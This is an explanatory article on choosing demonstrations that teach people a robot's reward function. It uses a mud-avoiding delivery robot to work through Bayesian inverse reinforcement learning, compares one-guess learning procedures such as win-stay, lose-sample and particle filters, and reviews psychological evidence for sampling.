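# Choosing examples of robot behavior for people who hold one guess at a time about its reward

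## What does it mean to teach a robot's reward by example, and why does it matter how people infer?

A reward function assigns a number to everything a robot might do. A robot that plans with one chooses the course of action with the highest total, so the function determines how the robot trades speed against distance from other cars, or a short route against a dry one. Engineers write these functions or fit them to data, but the people who ride in a self-driving car or share a path with a delivery robot rarely see them. Teaching by example can help those people learn what the function rewards. A teacher, usually a computer program, picks some situations, shows a person what the robot does in each, and leaves the person to work out what the robot is optimizing for.

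Teaching a robot's reward by example is meant to help people predict what the robot will do. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car that must change lanes quickly to make a right turn and brakes suddenly to merge behind another vehicle. A passenger who knows that the car puts safety far above speed will expect the braking, while one who doesn't may be frightened by it. Passengers need only a qualitative grasp of the car's trade-offs, not the ability to write down its reward function, as long as they can correctly predict how it will behave in traffic they have never seen it handle.

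In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) argue that people find it hard to work out which behavior maximizes a numerical reward, especially when the function has many terms or a term that is hard to define, such as "aggressiveness". They cite earlier work by Sukkerd and colleagues suggesting that people understand a robot better when demonstrations accompany the numbers.

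### Why a reward carries over to new situations

Suppose someone remembers that a delivery robot went left around the puddle outside the library. That memory doesn't help them predict what the robot will do at other corners. If they know how many extra steps the robot will take to avoid mud, they can work out what it will do at every corner in town. Ramachandran and Amir make the same point about machines that learn from an expert in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A learner that has the expert's reward can compute new behavior when the environment changes, while one that has only copied the expert's behavior cannot. But the learner must then plan. Lee and colleagues assume that a person who has the reward roughly right can also find the route that maximizes it, which seems safe on a small grid and much less safe in a crowded street.

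The usual form for a reward is a weighted sum of features, where a feature is some measurable property of what the robot does. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopt it for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how the different goals should trade off. For a robot that cares only about mud and distance, the sum is

reward = (mud weight × mud crossed) + (step weight × steps taken).

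The delivery robot in the study by Lee and colleagues has a weight of −3 on mud and −1 on each action (ignoring the 3.5 it earns for recharging its battery). A detour of two extra actions lowers its reward by 2 but avoids a loss of 3, so it goes around the mud. A detour of four extra actions would lower its reward by 4 to avoid the same loss, so it drives through. Doubling both weights would not change which of two routes it prefers. The examples can therefore convey only the ratio between the weights, which is the number of extra actions that avoiding mud is worth.

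### Why most situations reveal nothing

A car alone on a highway stays in its lane at the speed limit whether its designers made it cautious or aggressive, so a passenger who watches it for an hour learns nothing about which it is. Huang and colleagues give this example, and their driving simulator supports it. In most of its 21,216 highway situations, the car reaches its goal without having to deal with the one other vehicle on the road. A robot doing its normal work may take a long time to meet a situation that reveals its trade-offs.

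More footage of the same place does not resolve this ambiguity. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this claim for artificial learners whose rewards are weighted sums of features. Suppose two environments have the same features and the same true reward, but feasible paths in the second can differ from one another in their feature totals in ways that paths in the first cannot. Then some wrong reward fits all the feedback anyone could collect in the first environment, but feedback from the second would rule it out. For example, every path through a yard with no mud crosses zero mud, so the mud weight is multiplied by zero whatever its value, and a thousand deliveries leave it as uncertain as one delivery does.

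Larian and colleagues therefore have their teaching algorithm choose environments before it chooses what to show in them. In simulated grid worlds, rewards learned this way led to no loss in ten held-out environments, while the same amount of randomly drawn feedback left clear losses. Their learner is a machine and their teacher knows the true reward. Only the part of their work that depends purely on geometry transfers to human learners, who also cannot infer a weight from behavior that the weight does not affect.

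People seem to understand the value of choosing what to show. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues found in two experiments that participants act differently when teaching a task than when just performing it. They also found that even standard learning algorithms do better with the teaching demonstrations. The robots considered here have less freedom than those participants, because they always do what is best under their reward. The teacher can choose only where people see them act.

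### Working back from behavior to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding the reward an agent is optimizing, given its behavior in a variety of circumstances, what it could sense, and a model of its environment. It is the reverse of planning, which starts with a reward and works out the behavior. Ramachandran and Amir take this definition from a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell. The problem rarely has a single answer, because a large set of rewards makes the same behavior optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) call this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, since that makes all behavior equally good.

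Ramachandran and Amir respond by giving up on a single answer and keeping a probability for each candidate reward. This takes two ingredients. The *prior* is how probable a reward is before the learner sees an example. The *likelihood* is how probable the example would be if that reward were the true one. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the probability of the reward once the example is in:

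posterior = (likelihood × prior) ÷ (the sum of likelihood × prior over all candidate rewards).

With several examples, the learner multiplies their likelihoods together.

The prior matters more than it may appear to. People already have opinions about mud, so Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, drew it as plain yellow squares in a study of a simulated taxi robot to keep those opinions from influencing the answers. In their own model of the learner, Lee and colleagues assumed only that people expect each action to reduce the reward, and otherwise spread the probability evenly.

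The likelihood can be strict or forgiving. In the strict version, which Huang and colleagues call exact inference, an example has likelihood 1 under every reward that makes the robot's behavior optimal and 0 under every other, so each example rules out some candidates and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. In the forgiving version, which Ramachandran and Amir use, the likelihood rises smoothly with how good the behavior is under the candidate reward, so no candidate's probability ever drops to zero. A single parameter sets how reliably the learner expects the agent to pick the best action.

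In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed that people assume an agent acts rationally within its constraints, infer its goal by Bayes' rule, and predict what it will do when the constraints change. They developed the idea further in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). Narayan provides direct but slight evidence about how people reason about robots. Asked to explain their predictions in writing, 15 of 25 participants reasoned mostly about the costs and trade-offs of the features, while two mostly imitated the earlier demonstrations. The rest chiefly restated the task or commented on their own confusion or confidence. The sample is small, and the participants' written explanations may not reflect how they reached their answers.

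### Three rewards and two examples

For example, a person watching a delivery robot knows the three rewards it might have, but not which one is correct. The true reward is Balanced.

| Reward | Mud weight | Step weight | Prior | Detour of 2 extra steps | Detour of 4 extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | crosses the mud | crosses the mud |
| Balanced (true) | −3 | −1 | 0.2 | goes around | crosses the mud |
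| Mud-averse | −10 | −1 | 0.3 | goes around | goes around |

The weights for Balanced come from Lee and colleagues' robot. The weights for the other two and all the priors are invented. No detour on this robot's map is longer than nine steps, so Mud-averse always avoids mud. The priors describe a person who thinks a machine is quite likely to take the shortest route and rather unlikely to compromise.

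The teacher has two useful examples. In the *short-detour example*, the mud is easy to avoid, and the robot goes around it. A robot with the Shortest reward would have driven through the mud, so the example has likelihood 0 under Shortest and 1 under both Balanced and Mud-averse. The priors of the two remaining rewards sum to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and dividing each prior by this sum gives posteriors of 0.4 for Balanced and 0.6 for Mud-averse.

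In the *long-detour example* the robot crosses the mud. This rules out Mud-averse and leaves a total prior probability of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the posterior is 0.714 for Shortest and 0.286 for Balanced. Someone who sees both examples has only Balanced left.

| Examples seen | Shortest | Balanced | Mud-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| short detour | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| long detour | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 |
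| both | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An example with no mud in it has likelihood 1 under all three rewards and returns the first row unchanged.

The three rewards also stand in for a continuous range. Going around shows that the robot considers mud at least as bad as two extra steps, and crossing shows that it considers mud at most as bad as four. If the model included more rewards between those bounds, the teacher would next use an example with a three-step detour to narrow the range further.

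Huang and colleagues have the teacher pick the set of examples that maximizes the posterior probability of the true reward. The teacher knows the true reward and uses a model of the learner to compute each example's effect. Since checking every possible set takes a lot of computation, their program works greedily, adding whichever example raises that probability most and stopping when none raises it further. They show that this method comes close to the best possible set for a learner who starts with equal priors and rules out candidate rewards, because an example eliminates the same rewards whenever it appears, so there is no advantage in showing it later.

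For the mud robot, the rule picks the short detour first (0.4 versus 0.286) and then the long one. A teacher with time for only one example should therefore show the short detour. This doubles the probability the learner gives the true reward, but the learner now wrongly considers Mud-averse the most likely. If the teacher had shown the long detour instead, the learner would have favored Shortest, which is also wrong.

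These results depend on the strict likelihood. Under the forgiving one, suppose the learner expects the robot's odds of choosing the higher-reward route to multiply by *e* (about 2.7) for each point of reward that separates the two routes. After both examples, the learner gives Balanced a probability of about 0.64 and Shortest 0.35. The examples still favor Balanced, but they no longer rule out Shortest. Most of what follows uses the strict version because it makes the effect of how people store their beliefs easier to see.

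### What if a person keeps only one of the three?

All the numbers in the second table describe a *full-posterior learner*, who keeps a probability for every candidate and updates all of them after each example. The selection rule also assumes this kind of learner. Work in cognitive science suggests that people may not learn this way. Reviewing studies of categorization and prediction, Vul and colleagues (2014) report that people's average judgments match the average of the posterior, while individual answers vary across its whole range, each occurring about as often as its posterior probability predicts. This pattern would be expected if each person drew a single hypothesis from the posterior and answered from it.

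If a hundred people who have seen the short detour are full-posterior learners, each assigns probability 0.4 to Balanced and 0.6 to Mud-averse. If each instead holds one guess drawn from that posterior, about forty are certain of Balanced and about sixty are certain of Mud-averse. Asked how likely the robot is to cross the mud when the detour is long, both groups give an average answer of 40 percent. Narayan's written explanations could not distinguish the two kinds of learner either, since a participant who writes that mud is worth a few steps may be reporting the middle of a range or the only value they have in mind.

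Yet the groups differ in what the next example can do for them. Lee and colleagues argue that a demonstration informs a person only to the extent that it differs from what that person expected the robot to do. After seeing the long detour, every full-posterior learner goes from giving Balanced a probability of 0.4 to being certain of it. Among the one-guess learners, the forty who hold Balanced see just what they expected. The sixty who hold Mud-averse see that their guess is wrong, and their next guess depends on how they search for one. Under a procedure called win-stay, lose-sample, a person keeps a guess until an example counts against it and then draws a new one from the posterior. *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* (Bonawitz and colleagues, 2014) tested this procedure on adults and preschoolers. Someone who began with Shortest and saw only the long detour would have no reason to change their guess,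 even though that example raises the posterior probability of the true reward by almost half.

A teacher who follows the usual rule is therefore optimizing probabilities that perhaps no single learner holds. What should that teacher do differently if each person has only one of the three rewards in mind at a time?

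## How could someone with one guess revise it as examples arrive?

Any procedure for revising a single guess must specify when the person gives up the guess and how they get the next one. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several such procedures, which lead the same viewer to different beliefs about the robot.

To compare them, imagine 300 people watching the delivery robot, each with one guess drawn from the prior, so 150 guess Shortest, 60 guess Balanced and 90 guess Mud-averse. All 300 then see the short-detour example, in which the robot goes around the mud. Under the strict likelihood, the posterior is 0.4 for Balanced and 0.6 for Mud-averse, so a group that matches it has 120 people guessing Balanced and 180 guessing Mud-averse.

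### Drawing a fresh guess every time

The idea that people draw guesses comes from statistics. Computing a posterior exactly means scoring every hypothesis, which quickly becomes impractical, so statisticians often draw a few hypotheses at random and work with those. *Rational Randomness*, by Bonawitz, Gopnik and colleagues, compares this to finding the average roll of a die by rolling it many times instead of calculating it. Such techniques are called Monte Carlo methods.

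Independent sampling is the simplest way to turn this into a theory of learning. After every example, the person discards their guess and draws a new one from the posterior given everything seen so far. When the 300 viewers do this, about 120 draw Balanced and about 180 draw Mud-averse, so the split across the group matches the posterior.

The procedure makes many people switch guesses needlessly. Of the 60 people who held Balanced, 36 switch to Mud-averse, and 36 of the 90 who held Mud-averse switch to Balanced. So 72 people abandon a guess that fitted the example. Everyone also has to draw again after the next example, even if it shows nothing new.

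### Keeping a guess until it fails

An older idea is that people change their minds only when they turn out to be wrong. In 1952 the statistician Herbert Robbins analyzed a rule for choosing between two slot machines, in which the player stays with a machine as long as it pays. Ten years later the psychologist Frank Restle applied the same principle to learning a concept. In his model, the learner holds one hypothesis about what defines the concept until an item contradicts it, then picks another at random. Restle assumed that the learner remembers neither earlier hypotheses nor earlier items. But later experiments found that people do use both kinds of information, according to the history in *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*.

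In *A Simple Sequential Algorithm for Approximating Bayesian Inference*, Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2011) kept Restle's condition for giving up a guess but had the learner draw the next guess from the posterior given all the examples so far. They first called the procedure win-stay, lose-shift, and renamed it win-stay, lose-sample in 2014 to distinguish it from the older rule.

Of the 300 viewers, only the 150 who hold Shortest see their guess fail. They redraw with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, so 60 move to Balanced and 90 to Mud-averse. The other 150 keep their guesses. Balanced now has 60 + 60 = 120 people and Mud-averse has 90 + 90 = 180. These totals are the same as under independent sampling, but this method needs half as many draws and nobody abandons a guess that fits.

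The totals agree because strict evidence doesn't change the relative probabilities of the rewards it doesn't rule out. The people who keep their guess were already split two to three between Balanced and Mud-averse, and the people who draw a new guess split in the same ratio.

### When an example is unlikely but not impossible

The robot always takes its best route, but viewers may still treat its behavior as noisy evidence. They might misjudge the length of a detour or suspect that the robot sometimes makes mistakes. If the likelihood allows for such errors, the rule "keep the guess while it fits" no longer has a clear meaning.

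The version for noisy evidence makes keeping the guess a matter of chance. The person keeps it with a probability equal to the example's likelihood under that guess. In *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* the worked case involves colored blocks and a machine. Red blocks switch the machine on five times in six, green blocks three times in six and blue blocks once in six. Someone guesses that an unlabeled block is red, and the machine stays off. A red block would do that one time in six, so the person keeps "red" with probability 1/6 and redraws with probability 5/6. (One sentence in the paper's results swaps the two probabilities. The paper's formal definition and this worked case agree on the version given here.)

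A person who redraws a guess may get the same one again. Some older rules require switching to a different guess, and Bonawitz's team left open whether such a rule could match the posterior when evidence is noisy.

Here is how the short-detour example works for the mud robot under the forgiving likelihood used earlier, in which each point of reward multiplies the odds of the better route by *e*.

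| | Shortest | Balanced | Mud-averse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of going around | 0.12 | 0.73 | nearly 1 | |
| People holding the guess before | 150 | 60 | 90 | 300 |
| People who keep it | 18 | 44 | 90 | 152 |
| People who redraw and get it | 17 | 43 | 88 | 148 |
| People holding it afterwards | 35 | 87 | 178 | 300 |
| Posterior | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1 |

The group's guesses match the posterior again. This time, 16 people gave up Balanced even though it is the true reward and the example favored it. Some of them immediately drew it again.

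### Why the group matches the posterior

The match is no accident of these numbers. Let p(h) be the posterior probability of guess h before example d arrives, and suppose that the share of people holding h equals p(h). Let p(d|h) be the likelihood of the example under h, and let Z be the average likelihood across the group:

Z = the sum of p(d|h) × p(h) over all guesses h.

By Bayes' rule, the new posterior is

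p′(h) = p(d|h) × p(h) ÷ Z.

Now let each person keep their guess with probability c × p(d|h), where c is the same for every guess and small enough that no probability exceeds 1. Anyone who doesn't keep their guess draws a new one from p′.

The share of the whole group that held h and kept it is p(h) × c × p(d|h). Since p(h) × p(d|h) equals Z × p′(h), that share is cZ × p′(h). Adding it up over all guesses shows that a fraction cZ of the group stays put and a fraction 1 − cZ redraws. Of those who redraw, a share p′(h) get h. The share holding h afterwards is therefore

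cZ × p′(h) + (1 − cZ) × p′(h) = p′(h).

So the people who stay are distributed like the new posterior, and so are the people who redraw. The same argument applies to every later example. Bonawitz and colleagues give this proof in slightly different notation, where their constant corresponds to cZ here.

The converse also holds. If the redrawn guesses are distributed like p′ and the whole group's guesses are too, then the kept guesses must be as well. That can happen only if the chance of keeping a guess is proportional to its likelihood. Under a rule such as "keep the guess if the example was more likely than not", the group's guesses would no longer be distributed like p′.

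The match depends on several conditions, one of which is that viewers must draw their first guesses from the prior. If all 300 viewers began with Shortest because it is the obvious guess, they would all keep it after the long-detour example, although the posterior puts only 0.714 on Shortest. The short-detour example would restore the match at once, since it forces everyone to redraw.

The proof also requires that viewers use all the evidence when they redraw, and that one example not affect how likely another is once the reward is fixed. If viewers suspect that a teacher picked the examples to make a point, the likelihood changes, but the proof still holds if they use the new likelihood both to decide whether to keep their guess and to redraw.

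The proof applies to each person with their own prior, but averaging a group's posteriors does not always give the posterior for the group's average prior. If half the viewers begin with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for Shortest, Balanced and Mud-averse, and the other half begin with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the average is still the prior used here. But after the short detour, under the strict likelihood, about 131 of the 300 hold Balanced instead of 120. The difference is small in this case, but a researcher who compares a mixed group with a single posterior could mistake it for a failure of the theory.

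### How few redraws are enough?

The larger the constant c, the more likely people are to keep their guesses. With c = 0, nobody keeps a guess, which is independent sampling. With c = 1, the chance of keeping a guess is its likelihood, as in the block example. The largest possible value of c is 1 divided by the highest likelihood that any guess gives the example. This value produces the fewest redraws, and anyone whose guess gives the example that highest likelihood is certain to keep that guess.

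Suppose equal numbers of people guess red, green and blue, and the machine switches on. With c = 1 they keep their guesses with probabilities 5/6, 3/6 and 1/6, so half of them redraw. With c = 6/5 the probabilities are 1, 3/5 and 1/5, and only 40 percent redraw. With strict evidence the highest likelihood is already 1, so the two versions are the same.

The choice of resampling version matters most when an example doesn't distinguish between the rewards. For instance, if the robot picks the shorter of two dry routes that differ by a single step, all three rewards give that route a likelihood of 0.73, so the posterior doesn't change. With c = 1, about 81 of the 300 viewers redraw their guess anyway, while nobody does in the least-resampling version.

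To redraw less often, the person has to know how well the best rival guess predicts each example. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that a learner could sometimes work this out once in advance and then look it up. For their comparisons with human data they used c = 1, which requires knowing only how well the current guess predicts each example.

People may also reconsider less often than once per example. The proof still holds, since several examples can count as one large one. The likelihood of a batch is the product of its examples' likelihoods, so it shrinks quickly as the batch grows. Someone who guesses Balanced and watches four examples that each have likelihood 0.73 keeps the guess with probability 0.29 if they reconsider only at the end. The longer the batches, the more the learner resembles an independent sampler. It is hard to find out whether people naturally reconsider after each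 example, because asking for their guess may prompt them to reconsider.

### Learners who forget

In win-stay, lose-sample, the decision to stay depends only on the latest example, but the redraw depends on earlier examples too. Suppose two people guess red, one after seeing the machine switch on eight times and the other after seeing it switch on once. The machine then stays off, and each person redraws with probability 5/6. If all three colors were equally probable to begin with, a redraw gives red 95 percent of the time for the person who saw eight activations and 26 percent of the time for the other. Including the chance that they don't redraw, they hold red after this example 96 and 39 percent of the time, respectively.

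A forgetful learner loses this protection. *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* describes a version in which the person decides as usual whether to keep a guess, but redraws from a posterior based on only the last K examples. With K = 2, someone who saw the machine switch on eight times before it failed redraws from the same posterior as someone who saw it switch on once before it failed. As K grows, the learner approaches one who remembers everything. With K = 0, redraws come from the original prior. Restle's learner is even more forgetful, because every redraw gives all hypotheses an equal chance.

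The proof shows how much harm forgetting does. If people redraw from some distribution q(h) instead of p′(h), the group's share for h misses the posterior by

(1 − cZ) × (q(h) − p′(h)).

The error equals the fraction of people who redraw multiplied by how wrong their draws are. People who keep their guess don't add to the error, even if their memory is bad.

If the 300 viewers are Restle's learners, the 150 on Shortest redraw after the short-detour example and spread evenly over the three rewards. That leaves 50 people on Shortest, 110 on Balanced and 140 on Mud-averse. The 50 have returned to Shortest even though it didn't fit the example they just saw. If the 150 redrew from the original prior instead, 75 would return to Shortest.

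Remembering the latest example is enough to prevent that mistake, so after one example a learner with K = 1 does as well as one with perfect memory. The two differ when the long detour comes next, because the 180 people whose guess is Mud-averse must then draw a new one. With full memory, they all move to Balanced, the only reward left. With K = 1, they consider only the long detour, and about 129 of them pick Shortest, which the short detour had already ruled out.

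### Holding several guesses at once

A particle filter keeps a set of guesses, called particles, in place of a record of past examples. The learner begins by drawing the guesses from the prior. When an example arrives, the learner weights each guess by how likely the example is under that guess. It then draws a new set from the old one, picking guesses in proportion to their weights, so that good guesses multiply and bad ones disappear.

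A viewer of the mud robot who holds ten guesses in the proportions of the prior has five copies of Shortest, two of Balanced and three of Mud-averse. Under the strict likelihood, the short detour gives each copy of Shortest a weight of 0 and every other copy a weight of 1. Ten redraws then produce, on average, four copies of Balanced and six of Mud-averse.

With few particles, the set soon loses its variety, and reweighting can't restore a missing guess. For example, a viewer might start with three guesses, one of each reward. After the short detour, Balanced and Mud-averse have equal weights, and all three redraws are Mud-averse one time in eight. The viewer then loses Balanced, the true reward, although nothing counted against it. Balanced may also be missing from the start. Three draws from the prior miss it 51 percent of the time, and ten draws miss it 11 percent of the time.

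The filter stops working with a single particle, because that particle always has all the weight and redrawing returns the same guess. In *The pigeon as particle filter*, Daw and Courville examine a learner that holds only one guess, an estimate of how strongly a signal such as a bell or a light predicts food. The learner assumes that the true strength may drift a little between trials. After each trial, it treats its last estimate as certain and draws a new one that also takes the latest outcome into account. Because it carries no uncertainty from one trial to the next, it is overconfident and changes its estimate too slowly, so the average over many such learners lags behind the posterior.

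Daw and Courville partly fix this by letting the learner assume that the strength occasionally jumps to a new value. The further an outcome is from the learner's prediction, the more likely the learner is to infer a jump and draw a new estimate. The learner keeps its old estimate with probability proportional to the likelihood of the outcome, much as in win-stay, lose-sample. But the new estimate reflects only the latest outcome, so this is a forgetful learner with K = 1.

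They also point out that a lone learner can't copy a particle filter's redrawing exactly, because in a filter both the chance that a guess survives and the source of its replacement depend on the whole set of guesses. The matching proof suggests that the source of the replacement is the real obstacle. A single learner can decide whether to keep its guess from that guess's likelihood alone, and the group will still match the posterior, provided that replacements are drawn from the full posterior.

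### Making small changes to the current guess

In all the redraws so far, the new guess can be any guess, however different from the old one. But a person who has spent ten minutes believing that the robot hates mud may be more likely to conclude that it dislikes mud a little less than to start over. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2017) builds a procedure around this idea. The title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of theorists to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, replacing one beam at a time while the rest keeps them afloat.

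Their learners try to work out which parts of a device influence which others. Any two parts may have a link in one direction, a link in the other, or none. Excluding diagrams with loops, there are 25 possible diagrams for three parts, 543 for four and 29,281 for five, so a person can hardly consider them all. Bramley and colleagues' learner holds one diagram and a small store of recent evidence, and does the following after each observation:

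1. Add the observation to the store.
2. Pick one link and reconsider it, leaving the rest of the diagram as it is. Repeat this for a limited number of steps, which varies from one occasion to the next.
3. Adopt whatever diagram the search has reached. If it differs from the old one, empty the store and start collecting again.

This learner can discard evidence because the diagram already reflects it. Starting each search from the old guess preserves, very roughly, what the learner learned from the discarded observations.

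The learner can reconsider a link by choosing among its possible states at random, in proportion to their probabilities given the other links and the stored evidence. This method is called Gibbs sampling. The learner can also use hill climbing, which always takes the most probable state. Bramley and colleagues' model includes both methods and everything in between by raising the probabilities to a power.

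The mud robot has no links, but its three rewards can be ordered by mud weight, with Balanced in the middle, so that a local change means moving to a neighboring reward. If the 300 viewers use hill climbing, the short-detour example moves the 150 on Shortest to Balanced, because Shortest is now impossible. The 60 on Balanced move to Mud-averse, which is more probable (0.6 against 0.4), and the 90 on Mud-averse stay. That leaves 150 viewers on Balanced and 150 on Mud-averse. If everyone takes a second step before stopping, all 300 end up on Mud-averse, which is the most probable reward but not the correct one.

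A hill climber can also get stuck. Before any example, Mud-averse has a probability of 0.3, and its only neighbor, Balanced, has 0.2. A hill climber on Mud-averse never moves, even though Shortest, just beyond Balanced, has a probability of 0.5. Random sampling can get past Balanced because it sometimes accepts a less probable neighbor. If it continues long enough, it ends on each guess about as often as that guess's posterior probability given the evidence in the store. A short search ends close to where it began, so a person's successive guesses resemble each other even after a change. Win-stay, lose-sample doesn't predict this resemblance, because someone who redraws is as likely to choose a distant guess as a nearby one.

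### Where does the new guess come from?

Win-stay, lose-sample doesn't explain its hardest step, which is how a person draws a new guess. The guess must come from the posterior, but the procedure was supposed to spare the person from computing the posterior. Bonawitz's team acknowledges in a footnote that the learner still needs such draws, only less often than an independent sampler does. Bramley and colleagues object that the learner must also store all the past evidence and that the account doesn't explain how to draw from the posterior. *Rational Randomness* partly answers them by counting any process that produces equivalent draws as sampling from the posterior, even if the person never computes it.

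With strict evidence, a person can revise their guess by trial and error. They draw a reward at random from the prior, check it against every remembered example, and try again if it doesn't fit. The first reward that fits every example is an exact draw from the posterior. After the short detour, this takes two tries on average, because the rewards consistent with that example hold half the prior probability. After both mud examples it takes five, and someone who gives up after three finds Balanced only 49 percent of the time. The person needs more tries when the true reward is one they thought unlikely. Each try also requires working out what the robot would have done in every remembered situation.

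The viewer could also use importance sampling, which means calling a few candidates to mind, weighting each by how well it explains the examples, and picking one with probability proportional to its weight. Shi, Griffiths and colleagues (2010) found in simulations that models that compare new cases with stored ones can carry out some kinds of Bayesian inference, and that a few stored cases are often enough to account for human performance. Their tasks included speech perception and concept learning. For rewards, the stored cases might be other machines or people whose priorities the viewer already knows.

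Local search also works, since comparing two rewards requires only the ratio of their probabilities. After the short detour, the ratio of Balanced to Mud-averse is 0.2 to 0.3, which a person can use without summing over every reward. But a search that is too short favors guesses near the old one, just as a small set of candidates favors guesses that come easily to mind. The proof that the group matches the posterior assumes exact draws, so if people use one of these shortcuts and stop early, the group will drift from the posterior in a direction that depends on the shortcut.

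### How the procedures compare

The entries under "group matches posterior" assume that first guesses come from the prior and, for the first two rows, that redraws are exact. The experiments designed to distinguish the procedures rely mainly on the last column, because independent sampling and win-stay, lose-sample give identical group totals.

| Procedure | What the person remembers | Group matches posterior? | Does the next guess depend on the last? |
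|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | all examples | yes | no |
| Win-stay, lose-sample, strict or noisy | current guess and all examples | yes | yes, unless the person redraws |
| Restle's learner | current guess | no | yes, unless the person redraws |
| Forgetful learner | current guess and last K examples | no, but more closely as K grows | yes, unless the person redraws |
| Particle filter, many guesses | the set of guesses | closely | very little |
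| Particle filter, few guesses | the set of guesses | roughly, with true guesses sometimes lost | strongly |
| Local search | current guess and examples since it last changed | not in general | yes, even after a change, and more so when the search is short |

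## How strong is the evidence that people reason this way?

A person who holds one guess and a person who considers every possible reward can give the same answer to a single question, so evidence about how people reason has to come from patterns across many answers. None of the experiments described here involved a robot. Participants predicted baking times, sorted items into categories, worked out how toy blocks behave or learned invented words.

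### Scattered individuals, accurate groups

In 2006 Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has been in the oven for 45 minutes. Across topics from poem lengths to movie grosses, the median answer was close to the median of the posterior for someone who knew the real distribution. Individual answers varied widely, and Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) point out in *One and Done?* that they followed the whole spread of the posterior. They would have clustered around the best answer if everyone had worked it out and then made a small slip. According to the *sampling hypothesis*, the answers spread out this way because each person answers from one or a few guesses drawn from the posterior.

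Scatter alone is weak support, because people might also scatter if they knew the full posterior but responded noisily, or if they used probability matching, giving each answer about as often as it is likely to be right. Goodman and colleagues (2008) helped to rule out both explanations by reanalyzing data from more than 100 people who had studied members of two categories and then sorted new items. A model that averaged over all possible sorting rules predicted almost perfectly what share of people would put each item in each category. But it predicted poorly how any one person sorted seven test items, even when random errors were added to the model. Each person seemed to apply one rule, or a few, to all seven.

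In the mud robot example, suppose people have seen the short detour, so the posterior is 0.4 for Balanced and 0.6 for Mud-averse. They now predict what the robot will do when the dry route is four steps longer and when it is five steps longer. Balanced crosses the mud both times, and Mud-averse goes around both times. People who match probabilities separately on each question give the same answer to both only 52 percent of the time (0.4² + 0.6²), whereas people who answer both questions from one guess always give the same answer.

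### Is one guess ever enough?

Vul and colleagues argue that answering from a single guess can be the best use of a person's time. Suppose a question has two possible answers, with posterior probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Someone who always picks the more probable answer is right 80 percent of the time. Someone who draws one guess, picking each answer with its posterior probability, is right 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

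If a person draws several guesses and goes with the majority, let q be the probability that the majority favors the better answer. Then

chance of being right = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p).

The figure is 68 percent with one guess, 74 percent with three and 77 percent with five. The first guess adds 18 points to the 50 percent expected from a coin toss, and the next two together add only six.

Extra guesses also take time. Suppose each answer takes three seconds to give and each guess takes 0.3 seconds to draw. Someone with five minutes to answer as many questions as possible, all with p = 0.8, would do best by drawing one guess per question.

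| Guesses per question | Chance of being right | Questions answered | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin toss) | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 68% | 91 | 62 |
| 3 | 74% | 77 | 57 |
| 5 | 77% | 67 | 51 |

Vul and colleagues did the general calculation, treating every value of p between 0.5 and 1 as equally likely. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, one guess is best when acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a guess. If wrong answers carry no penalty, drawing any guess is worthwhile only when acting takes at least twice as long as drawing one. They consider a ratio of acting time to drawing time near ten reasonable for laboratory tasks, but call that speculation.

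This argument shows that a one-guess learner could be sensible, but it isn't evidence that people are one-guess learners. It also assumes many small decisions made under time pressure. A pedestrian who steps in front of a delivery robot makes one decision, and a mistake could be serious. Vul's team raises this problem with the example of Russian roulette, where a player who considers only one or two possibilities may never think of the chamber with the bullet.

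If people adjust their effort sensibly, they should draw more guesses when more is at stake. The team tested this with 25 published studies in which people repeatedly chose between options that paid off with different probabilities. Participants came closer to always choosing the better option in studies where doing so earned more money. The correlation between the stakes and the estimated number of guesses was .61 (95 percent confidence interval .28 to .81). But the researchers inferred the number of guesses from how often people chose the better option, so anything else that made participants choose more carefully, such as paying closer attention, would also have raised the estimate.

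### Preschoolers and the spilled bag

Denison, Bonawitz and colleagues (2010), in *Preschoolers sample from probability distributions*, tested the sampling hypothesis with 40 four-year-olds. An experimenter counted 20 red blocks and five blue ones with the child, poured them into a bag and pretended to knock the bag over next to a toy that either color could switch on. The toy lit up, and the child guessed which color had fallen in. On the first try, 70 percent said red, which was reliably above half but not reliably different from the 80 percent of blocks that were red. If the children always chose the more likely color, all of them would have said red.

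We can't tell from one percentage which process produced it, though. If 40 percent of the children always chose the likelier color and the other 60 percent answered at random, 70 percent would also say red.

The children answered the same question about two more spills. When a week passed between spills, their answers did not differ reliably from independent draws, although some dependence on the previous answer remained. When all three spills happened in one session, 16 of 20 children alternated between red and blue. Neither independent sampling nor win-stay, lose-sample predicts this alternation. Each spill was a new event, so the children had no earlier guess to revise, and some may have taken a repeated question as a hint to say something different.

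### Following each person's guesses

Independent sampling and win-stay, lose-sample produce the same group totals (see the proof in the previous section), so the experiments in *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* tracked how each person's guess changed from one example to the next.

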